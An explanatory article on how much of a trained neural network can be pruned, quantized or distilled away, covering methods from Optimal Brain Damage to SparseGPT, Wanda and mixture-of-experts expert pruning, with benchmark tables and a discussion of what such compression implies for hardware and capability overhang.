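# Removable capacity in trained neural networks and what it implies for capability overhang

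## What are removable capacity and capability overhang?

A trained neural network usually stores more numbers and does more arithmetic than it needs for the tasks people test it on. Removable capacity is the share of a trained model's storage or computation that an engineer can remove while a stated ability stays within a stated tolerance. Capability overhang is ability that existing models or hardware could provide but that is not yet in use. One argument linking the two is that if networks have a lot of removable capacity, someone may suddenly make a powerful system far cheaper to run, and many copies of it could appear at once.

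### Parameters, tokens and the cost of a model

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures how badly the network predicted each next token, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually words or pieces of words. The training dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained about 16 billion words, which became 23 billion tokens. Inference is running the finished model with its weights fixed.

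Researchers count the cost of both in FLOP, single floating-point operations. For a dense model, meaning one in which every weight takes part in processing every token, two approximations cover most purposes. With N parameters and D training tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The 2 is one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training needs the forward pass and then a backward pass, which traces the error back through the network. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the program has to compute how the error depends on both the weights and each layer's inputs, as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights coding model, explains. That adds four operations per weight to the forward pass's two, for a total of six. In October 2026, *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a scaling study of networks that reuse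 one block of layers several times, still called this the usual convention.

The formulas omit the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text. Attention is the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. From the counts that Kaplan and colleagues give, the ratio of this extra compute to 2N is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model 4,096 wide, the extra compute is 2% of 2N at 1,024 tokens and more than two and a half times 2N at 131,072 tokens. Deleting individual weights does not reduce it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a similar term for vocabulary and shows that, for models of a fixed shape, both corrections matter more as N falls. The 2N shorthand is therefore least accurate for small models, which are what compression produces.

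### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning deletes weights, neurons, layers or larger parts from a network. Engineers often retrain what remains to recover lost accuracy, then prune again.

Quantization stores weights, or computes with them, using fewer bits per weight, such as 4 instead of 16. It keeps every weight but makes each one less precise, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

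Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student is normally a separate network with its own weights, so distillation transfers only behavior.

### Why a percentage needs a task and a tolerance

A claim that 90% of a network is removable is meaningful only if it specifies which ability must be preserved and how much of that ability can be lost, because the whole network is removable if the tolerance is loose enough.

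Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, turned this into a definition for pruning. A network's "prune potential" is the largest fraction of its weights that a given pruning method can delete while

(average loss of the pruned network on D) − (average loss of the original on D) ≤ δ

Here D is a distribution of inputs (not the count of training tokens above) and δ is the tolerance. They set δ at half a percentage point of test error, then tested the same image classifiers on ordinary pictures and on pictures with blur, bad weather, noise and other damage. For VGG16, a standard network trained on small photographs in ten classes, the prune potential was 98% on ordinary pictures and averaged about 81% on the damaged ones. The share of weights left after pruning was therefore about 19% for damaged pictures, more than nine times the 2% for ordinary ones.

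Another network in the same tests, WRN16-8, also started at 98% and lost only about two points. A third, ResNet20, had a prune potential of about 85% on clean pictures, but this fell to zero as random noise increased, even though a person could still classify the noisy pictures. Both figures are correct for ResNet20 because prune potential depends on the pictures used to measure it.

Liebenwein and colleagues conclude that a better measure of real excess would take the minimum or average over a variety of tasks. This is hard to do for a language model, because people use it for thousands of tasks and researchers measure only a few.

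### Storage, inference and training savings

A percentage saving is also meaningful only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Storage savings reduce the memory a model occupies, inference savings reduce the computation needed to run it, and training savings reduce the computation needed to produce it. A method can produce one of these savings without the others.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts storage by three quarters but doesn't change the number of operations, though each may take less time or energy if the chip supports low precision. Deleting half the individual weights, scattered across the network, halves the arithmetic in theory, but Liebenwein and colleagues note that this gives little speed-up in practice compared with removing whole neurons or filters. Ordinary chips multiply numbers in blocks, so they still process the zeros left by the deleted weights.

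Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel subnetworks but send each token through only a few, so they need even more storage relative to computation. The compute formulas still work for them if N counts only the weights active on each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already counted weights this way for a model that used half of them on each token. Two commenters on the LessWrong post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* argued over whether mixtures of experts save compute in training or in inference. Under the formulas, they save compute in both because each formula uses the active N, but they require more storage.

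Most confusion is about training savings. Suppose an engineer has a dense model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens and stored at 16 bits per weight. The engineer deletes half the weights, removing whole neurons so that the hardware can skip them, and the model still passes its test.

| | Full model | Half the weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| Inference, per token | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
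| Training already done | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The last row does not change, because the training compute had already been used before the deletion. If the engineer then retrains the smaller network on 10 billion tokens to repair the damage, that adds 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 2.5%, to the total training compute. *Lost in Pruning* uses much more compute because it retrains after every round of pruning, each time for as many passes over the data as the original training. Deletion saves compute only when the model is run. Each token now takes 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP, so after 1.2 trillion tokens the savings equal the compute used in the original training.

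It is easy to make the same mistake about distillation. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, described Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made for about $600, of which $500 went to example outputs from a much larger OpenAI model and $100 to training on them. In a blind comparison with that larger model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. But the $600 covers only the last step and excludes the cost of training the OpenAI model and LLaMA, the Meta model whose weights the Stanford researchers started from.

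Saving compute on training would require finding the small network before training begins. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that pruning after training makes inference more efficient, while pruning before training, if it can be made to work, would also make training more efficient.

The distinction matters in law because some laws impose requirements on a model or its developer when the model's training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

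### Three meanings of overhang

Hardware overhang is a situation in which hardware sufficient to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. In a 2010 talk summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that if runaway growth in machine intelligence ever happens, it would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early, because computers would already be cheap by the time late software arrived. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was using the phrase "hardware overhang" by 2011. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes him reasoning that hardware improves with every year the algorithm stays undiscovered, so the first AI will probably run on a machine several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires.

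Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea of an overhang in a chapter on takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to far greater ability. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. An overhang is one reason to expect a faster takeoff. The research group AI Impacts later wrote the widely cited definition, *Hardware overhang* (2018), which also describes the alternative, where the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive and the first powerful systems stay rare.

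Efficiency overhang consists of available software savings that nobody has yet found or applied. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes the same thing as new algorithms being able to use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. For chess, *Measuring hardware overhang*, which measures software gains despite its title, puts the gain of modern algorithms over older ones at two orders of magnitude in compute, or ten years of time. The old computers could have run the new chess programs, but people took years to write them.

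Capability overhang, in current use, concerns what people do with models they already have. When GPT-4 came out, Clark wrote that it had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything it could do, and users would discover the rest over the following years. By OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the emphasis had moved from undiscovered to unused ability, and the term meant the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Mollick (2026) similarly writes in *The Overhang* that the models of September 2026 are already enough to transform large parts of the economy. These uses of the term don't depend on the size of a network. Compression matters to them only because it can make abilities affordable that were too expensive to use.

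Writers often switch between these meanings. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless, since with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. It prefers to define the term by how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. One commenter listed other uses, including rapid optimization to much less compute once an AI reaches a sufficient capability.

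Removable capacity in a trained network is a kind of efficiency overhang. Removing it creates hardware overhang because the same machines can then run more copies of the network. If the computation per copy falls by a factor of ten, they can run up to ten times as many copies, memory permitting.

### The inference under test

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argues in *Neural Net Sparsity* (2022) that once any neural network reaches some performance goal, someone can probably then create a much more efficient network that reaches it too, "potentially orders of magnitude smaller or faster". Branwen considers this relevant to AI risk as well as engineering, and collects papers that report reductions from 50% to "~17,000%", which presumably means a factor of about 170. The papers don't share a common task or tolerance for lost performance, so the range shows that large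 reductions happen but is of little use for predicting the size of the next one.

The thesis is that the expensive network comes first and the cheap one follows. It doesn't specify how long "thereafter" lasts or imply that training will cost less, and Branwen remarks that the smaller networks typically cannot be trained from scratch. In the comments on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, Branwen connected the same point to hardware overhang, arguing that the surest way to get a small, fast model is to start with a big, slow one. The respondent agreed that inference would get cheaper but doubted that the drop would be nearly so large.

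The thesis implies a faster takeoff only if three further conditions hold. The saving must be large for the particular ability that matters, which may tolerate less removal than an image benchmark does. It must become possible soon after the ability itself appears, and it must still be unused when the powerful system arrives. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought this last condition unlikely to hold, because a project struggling to reach human level would make every improvement it could along the way, and it would be surprising if easy ones remained at the end.

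## How much of a dense network can be pruned after training?

With retraining, researchers have removed about 90% of the weights in some image classifiers without losing accuracy. Large language models can lose a much smaller share. Most pruning methods for them skip retraining because it takes too much compute, and performance has usually declined by the time half the weights are gone. Pruning cuts the time needed to run the model by a smaller percentage than it cuts the weights.

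### Deleting the smallest weights and retraining

Magnitude pruning assumes that a weight close to zero contributes little. It works like this:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Delete every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold.
3. Retrain the surviving weights from their current values, holding the deleted ones at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy starts to drop.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) pruned AlexNet and VGG-16, two image classifiers trained on 1.2 million photographs. They cut AlexNet ninefold, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its first guess was wrong on 42.8% of pictures both before and after. They cut VGG-16 thirteenfold, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error fell slightly.

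Much of the reduction depended on retraining. Without it, AlexNet could lose half its weights with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy began to fall when about a third remained. A single round of pruning and retraining allowed a fivefold cut in weights, and repeated rounds allowed a ninefold cut. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours to train the original network.

Pruning cut the arithmetic by a factor of three for AlexNet and five for VGG-16, less than it cut the number of weights. About 59 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights are in its last three layers, which do 8% of the arithmetic. The earlier layers slide small filters across the whole image, so they use each weight many times, and they kept 35% or more of their weights. AlexNet's factor of three also includes multiplications skipped because an input was zero. By the paper's layer counts, deleting weights alone reduced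 the arithmetic by a factor of about 2.4.

### Second-order pruning

A small weight can still matter if the error rises steeply when it changes. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, addressed this in 1989 by estimating each weight's saliency, meaning the increase in training error E that deleting it would cause. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the change in error is

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (for i ≠ j) + higher-order terms

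Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as weight i changes, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ describes how weights i and j interact. Three approximations leave only the curvature term:

- Training has converged, so the network sits at a minimum and every slope gᵢ is zero.
- The weights don't interact, so the hᵢⱼ terms drop out.
- The error is close to quadratic near the minimum, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

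Deleting weight i means changing it by −uᵢ. Its saliency is therefore

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ uᵢ²

A weight of 0.1 with curvature 200 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 1 with curvature 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, and Optimal Brain Damage would delete the second.

Computing all the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the slopes. On a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, Le Cun and colleagues deleted 60% of them and, after retraining, got almost the same performance. The saliencies predicted the rise in error well until about 30% of the parameters had been deleted, after which the neglected interactions between parameters began to matter.

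Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced a few years later, keeps the interactions. It uses the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, and lets all the other weights adjust to make up for the deleted one. For weight w_q, the best adjustment and the resulting increase in error are

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

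where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. If the weights didn't interact, [H⁻¹]_qq would equal 1/h_qq and the second formula would reduce to the Optimal Brain Damage saliency. In every problem that Hassibi and Stork examined, the weights did interact strongly. On three small logic benchmarks, their method matched the original accuracy with 24%, 38% and 10% of the weights, without retraining.

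But H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 10 billion weights would need 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store.

### One-shot pruning of language models

One-shot methods prune a trained model without retraining it. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, brought the Optimal Brain Surgeon idea to large language models by treating each layer as a separate problem. The pruned layer only has to reproduce its own earlier output on some sample text. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, the algorithm tries to minimize

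‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

M is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Ŵ holds the adjusted weights. The Hessian of this smaller problem depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every row of W. For a layer with 12,288 inputs, the width of GPT-3, the Hessian has about 150 million entries, which fit easily on one GPU.

Once different rows lose different weights, though, each row would need its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT avoids this by working from left to right:

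1. Run 128 passages of web text through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Take the next 128 columns of W and mark the weights whose deletion would cause the least error by the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula.
3. Go through those columns one at a time, setting the marked weights to zero and adjusting only the weights further right to compensate.
4. Move to the next 128 columns, and after the last of them to the next layer.

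SparseGPT doesn't change a column of weights after finishing it, so all rows can share one sequence of matrix inverses. In a test on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this shortcut made the error in each layer's output about 20% higher on average than with the exact solution. But SparseGPT could prune a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU.

Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed, drops the adjustments altogether. It gives the weight from input j to output i the score

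S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample tokens. Wanda compares scores only among weights that feed the same output and deletes the lowest-scoring share of each group. The reason for including the inputs is that language models above about 6 billion parameters develop a few features roughly 100 times larger than the rest. A tiny weight on one of those can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

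In this example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the sample contains two tokens. Input 1 is 0.6 on the first token and 0.8 on the second, so its norm is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Input 2 is 6 and then 8, so its norm is 10. The task is to delete one of the two weights feeding each output.

| | Input 1 (norm 1) | Input 2 (norm 10) | Magnitude deletes | Wanda deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A, weights | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
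| Output A, Wanda scores | 0.9 | 2.0 | | |
| Output B, weights | 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Output B, Wanda scores | 0.03 | 5.0 | | |

The methods give different results for output A, which was originally 1.74 for the first token and 2.32 for the second. Magnitude pruning leaves 0.54 and 0.72, while Wanda leaves 1.2 and 1.6. Wanda stays much closer to the original values because a weight's Wanda score equals the size of the change in the output, measured over the whole sample, when only that weight is removed.

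An adjustment like SparseGPT's could do better still by raising the surviving weight from 0.2 to 0.29, which restores both outputs exactly. This works perfectly only because the two inputs in this example rise and fall together, which real inputs do only partly.

Wanda's advantage over SparseGPT is speed. Computing the scores for LLaMA-65B took 5.6 seconds with Wanda and 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT. Later work builds on Wanda's score. For example, *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed over one region of the network at a time.

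### How quickly language models degrade

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on Meta's LLaMA models, using perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Sparsity is the fraction of weights deleted.

| Sparsity | 7B, magnitude | 7B, SparseGPT | 7B, Wanda | 65B, magnitude | 65B, SparseGPT | 65B, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
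| 0% | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 50% | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| 60% | about 600 | 10.51 | 10.66 | 9.34 | 5.82 | 5.83 |
| 80% | about 100,000 | about 200 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 | 32.80 | about 2,000 |

All of these models perform very badly at 80% sparsity, although AlexNet could be pruned beyond that level without losing accuracy. Moderate sparsity does less damage to larger models. In OPT, another family of Meta models, Frantar and Alistarh found that 50% sparsity raised perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85 at 125 million parameters but lowered it from 8.35 to 8.21 at 175 billion. On two other text collections, the larger model's perplexity rose slightly.

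Whether half of a model's weights can be removed without much loss also depends on the test. LLaMA-65B averaged 67.0% on seven fairly easy benchmarks, and 66.7% after Wanda deleted half its weights. Sun and colleagues tested smaller models on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and the drops were larger. LLaMA-2-13B fell from 61.7% to 55.0%, and LLaMA-2-7B from 52.1% to 39.3%.

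For capability overhang, it is useful to compare a pruned model with an unpruned model of about the same size. Pruned to half its weights, or about 32 billion, LLaMA-65B has a perplexity of 4.57, only slightly better than the unpruned 30B model's 4.77. LLaMA-13B pruned to half its weights has a perplexity of 6.15, which is worse than the unpruned 7B model's 5.68. So if a developer has already trained models in several sizes, one-shot pruning of a large one gives roughly the performance of the next size down.

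Part of the contrast with AlexNet comes from retraining. Without it, AlexNet could lose only half its weights, which is close to what the largest language models tolerate. When Sun and colleagues retrained the half-pruned LLaMA-7B for three days on four GPUs, its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the unpruned model's 5.68. Retraining a large language model for more than twice its original training time, as was done with AlexNet, might well permit deeper cuts, but it would be enormously expensive.

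Even without retraining, magnitude pruning could remove half of AlexNet's weights but no more than about 10% of OPT-175B's before causing serious damage, so retraining doesn't explain everything. This difference fits the explanation about a few very large features.

### Removing neurons and layers

Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads, layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model, experts. Deleting a neuron removes a row from one weight matrix and a column from the next, so both matrices shrink and any chip can run them faster. But it also removes the neuron's useful weights along with its useless ones. Frantar and Alistarh give the example of ResNet50, an image classifier. Good methods can delete 90% of its individual weights, but removing more than half of the network in whole columns without losing accuracy is hard, even with extensive retraining.

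Recent methods have improved on this without changing the overall conclusion. *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (Yu, An and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) groups neurons by the kind of text they process and prunes each group separately, without retraining, so that pruning based on a small text sample is less likely to remove neurons needed for other kinds of text. The accuracy figures below are averages over seven benchmarks for the version of the method that builds on a structured pruning method related to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

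| Removed | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-70B perplexity | LLaMA-2-70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 66.7% | 3.32 | 73.6% |
| 20% | 6.31 | 62.9% | 3.97 | 72.2% |
| 30% | 7.23 | 59.8% | 4.46 | 71.3% |
| 40% | 8.67 | 55.0% | 5.01 | 68.8% |

The accuracy figures are more reliable than the perplexities. The sample text used to guide the pruning came from the same Wikipedia collection as the perplexity test, which probably makes the perplexities look better than they would on other text.

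Removing entire layers is simpler. Each transformer layer adds a correction to a running representation of the text:

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + f(x⁽ˡ⁾)

If the correction is small, the next layer receives nearly the same input with or without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Choose a number of layers to remove, n.
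2. For every possible block of n layers, measure the angle between the representation entering the block and the one leaving it, averaged over sample text.
3. Remove the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side.
4. Optionally, "heal" the model with a little further training. They used 164 or 328 million tokens.

The smallest angles were mostly among the deeper layers, although the last layer had to stay. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of layers for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen family.

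The deep layers contributed to abilities that MMLU barely tested, so the long plateau in MMLU scores before the sudden drop overstates how many layers were unused. The healed models' prediction error on web text rose steadily with every layer removed, including through the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Scores fell with any amount of removal on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

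Developers who want to prune further usually train the pruned model on the original's outputs, a method called distillation. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines structured pruning with distillation to make a smaller Polish-language model.

### Why small models tolerate less

*COMPACT* (Kwek and Yin, 2025) tested several structured pruning methods on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. With the earlier methods, removing 10% of the parameters reduced MMLU scores to near the level of guessing in every case but one. The paper's own method allowed more pruning before scores collapsed, but with 35% of the parameters removed, they were only marginally above guessing.

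One likely reason is that developers often train small models on far more text per weight than would be the most efficient use of training compute, so these models rely more on each weight. Developers do this because a small model takes little compute to run afterward. Gromov and colleagues offer the same hypothesis, and add that a deep model may be able to spare more layers. If the training explanation is right, developers who train small models for longer are already using some of the spare capacity that pruning would otherwise remove.

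Another reason is that small models hold a larger share of their weights in their vocabulary tables. A language model has a table that turns tokens into vectors and usually another that turns vectors back into tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens and vectors of length D, the two tables hold 2VD weights, while the weights in the layers grow roughly with D² times the number of layers. With V = 100,000 and D = 1,000, the tables hold 200 million weights, about 40% of a half-billion-parameter model. With D = 8,000, they hold 1.6 billion, about 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model. A method that only removes layers must therefore remove a larger share of a small model's layers to reach the same overall percentage. Kwek and Yin avoid this by deleting the rarest tokens from the vocabulary as well as neurons from the layers.

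### Why deleting weights saves less time than expected

To avoid multiplying by scattered zeros, a GPU has to look up where the nonzero weights are. The lookups break memory reads into small, irregular pieces, and the list of positions also takes up memory. Each position can need 16 bits or more, even when the weight is only 8 bits. In a review of earlier work, Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) note in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that scattered pruning often brings negligible gains, and sometimes a slowdown, even at 95% sparsity.

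CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, gain more speed from pruning. Using software built for sparse models, Frantar and Alistarh ran a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model on an 18-core CPU 1.82 times as fast as the dense version at 50% sparsity and 2.16 times as fast at 60%. The ideal speedups would be 2 and 2.5 times.

Since the Ampere generation, NVIDIA GPUs have supported the 2:4 pattern, in which every group of four consecutive weights must contain at least two zeros. The chip stores the two remaining values and a 2-bit position for each. At 16 bits per weight, a group takes 36 bits instead of 64, which saves 44% of the storage. At 4 bits per weight, it takes 12 bits instead of 16, which saves only 25%, so pruning saves a smaller share of the storage when a model is already quantized. Special circuits use the positions to fetch only the matching inputs and skip the other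 multiplications. This doubles peak speed, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, reports a gain of nearly 2× for the matrix operations themselves.

Measured speed-ups are lower. Frantar and Alistarh timed individual layers of OPT-175B and found speed-ups of 1.54 to 1.79 times. Sun and colleagues found a speed-up of about 1.6 times for layers of LLaMA-65B, but only 1.24 times for the whole of LLaMA-7B, which took 251 milliseconds to run instead of 312 after half the weights in its layers were removed.

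The bachelor's thesis *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (Marini, 2026) gives two reasons for such shortfalls. Many operations in a network aren't matrix multiplications, and the chip often waits for data from memory instead of calculating. As a rough check, if the 7B model's matrix multiplications also ran 1.6 times as fast, they must have taken only about half of its original running time.

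The 2:4 pattern also does more damage than choosing weights freely, because two weights in every group of four must be removed even when all four are important. When Wanda removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights, perplexity was 7.26 with free choice and 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern. LLaMA-65B pruned to the 2:4 pattern had a perplexity of 6.25, worse than the unpruned 7B model's 5.68, though it still scored higher than that model on the seven accuracy benchmarks.

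Retraining recovers much of this loss. Three days on four GPUs lowered the 7B model's perplexity from 11.53 to 7.02. Mishra and colleagues recommend repeating the whole training run after pruning, which roughly doubles the training compute but reduces the compute needed for inference. Leaving the most sensitive parts unpruned also helps, and takes less compute than retraining. Marini left two of Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks unpruned and cut perplexity by about two-thirds, although this was with magnitude pruning, which does especially badly under the 2:4 rule.

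In the table below, the savings for the image classifiers and for structured pruning are calculated from the operations removed, and the speed-ups are based on measured times.

| Method and model | Removed | Ability kept | Inference saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning with retraining, AlexNet | 89% of weights | Error unchanged at 42.8% | 3× fewer operations, if the chip can skip zeros | Han and colleagues |
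| Magnitude pruning with retraining, VGG-16 | 93% of weights | Error 31.5% → 31.3% | 5× fewer operations, if the chip can skip zeros | Han and colleagues |
| SparseGPT, OPT-2.7B | 50% of layer weights, scattered | Perplexity 12.47 → 13.48 | 1.82× faster on a CPU | Frantar and Alistarh |
| Wanda with the 2:4 pattern, LLaMA-7B | 50% of layer weights | Average accuracy 60.0% → 48.5%, or 56.2% after retraining | 1.24× faster on a GPU | Sun and colleagues |
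| Neuron and head removal, LLaMA-2-70B | 30% | Average accuracy 73.6% → 71.3% | About 30% fewer operations | Yu and colleagues |
| Layer removal with healing, Llama-2-70B | About 40% of layers | MMLU nearly unchanged, mathematics worse | About 40% fewer operations | Gromov and colleagues |

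## What does a pruned model lose?

A pruned model usually loses some abilities long before others. For example, Gromov and colleagues found that a pruned Llama-2-70B kept nearly all of its MMLU score but got worse at school mathematics. If deleting part of a network leaves a test score unchanged, the part may have been unused, it may have supported abilities that the test doesn't cover, or the remaining parts may be able to do its work. Mixture-of-experts models are useful for distinguishing these cases because an engineer can count how often the model uses each expert and then delete that entire expert.

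### How engineers choose which experts to delete

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the highest scorers, often 8 out of 128 or 256. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the selected experts:

h(x) = Σ gₖ(x) fₖ(x)

Here fₖ(x) is the output of expert k, and gₖ(x) is its gate weight, the share the router gives it. If an engineer deletes an expert, the router sends that expert's tokens to the expert with the next-highest score. Each token still passes through eight experts, so the deletion reduces storage but not computation per token. The same machines can therefore hold more copies of the model.

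Storage often limits the use of these models. In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) note that experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Deleting half the experts would cut the model's memory use from about 240 GB to 125 GB.

To choose the experts, engineers run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and compute a score for each expert. Common scores are:

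- Routing frequency, the number of tokens the router sends to the expert.
- Gate mass, the sum of the expert's gate weights over those tokens.
- Mean activation norm, the average size of the expert's output, ‖fₖ(x)‖, over those tokens.
- REAP, the average of gate weight times output size over those tokens.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived REAP from the error that a deletion causes. If expert i replaces expert j on a token, the main part of the error is at most gⱼ(‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖). The replacement varies from token to token, so REAP works with the part that is known in advance and deletes the experts with the lowest

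Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that expert j processes

Suppose one expert handles many tokens weakly and another handles a few tokens strongly:

| | Common expert | Rare expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens received (routing frequency) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Gate weight on each | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Output size on each | 2 | 6 |
| Gate mass | 100 | 10 |
| REAP score | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Pruning by routing frequency or gate mass would delete the rare expert, while pruning by REAP would delete the common one. The choice of criterion can determine whether the pruned model still works. When Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, its average coding score fell from 0.636 to 0.619 with REAP and to 0.010 with routing frequency.

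All of these scores treat experts one at a time, as Optimal Brain Damage treats weights. Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, also accounts for pairs. If two experts contribute a and b to the same token, deleting both produces a squared error of up to (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and scoring them separately leaves out the 2ab. HOPE records the average product for every pair of experts and searches for the set of deletions with the lowest total error. With half the experts removed, it beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, and scored higher in all six comparisons.

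### Removing half the experts from a coding model

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tested how far a general model can shrink if its user only wants it to write code. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts each. Jha scored the experts with REAP, using calibration text that was 70% coding and 30% general. The benchmarks were HumanEval+, with 164 Python problems, and MBPP+, with 378. Scores on both are the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt.

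| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity, general chat | Perplexity, code | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.890 | 0.772 | 5.20 | 5.38 | 36.0 billion |
| 75% | 0.890 | 0.759 | 5.80 | 5.42 | 27.0 billion |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.728 | 12.00 | 5.49 | 19.0 billion |
| 37.5% | 0.860 | 0.733 | 30.99 | 5.89 | 15.0 billion |
| 25% | 0.787 | 0.659 | 30.92 | 5.45 | 10.9 billion |

With half its experts removed, the model solved one more HumanEval+ problem than before but 17 fewer MBPP+ problems, a statistically significant loss of 4.5 points on MBPP+. Its perplexity on general chat more than doubled.

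Jha's explanation is that half the experts carried abilities that coding never uses. Some of Jha's other measurements fit this only partly. Every expert in the Qwen model received tokens during calibration, so none was idle. When Jha ran the full model over its own solutions to the coding problems, 49% to 60% of the gate mass went to the three quarters of experts that the smallest version lacks. If the model used all experts equally, that share would have been 75%. The deleted experts were less important to coding than the rest, but they still contributed substantially, and the remaining experts could take over much of their role.

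The problems the smallest version failed had not relied much more on the deleted experts than the problems it solved. The difference was 1.0 percentage point of gate mass, within the margin of error. Jha concludes that deep pruning reduces the model's overall capacity rather than removing the particular expert a problem needs.

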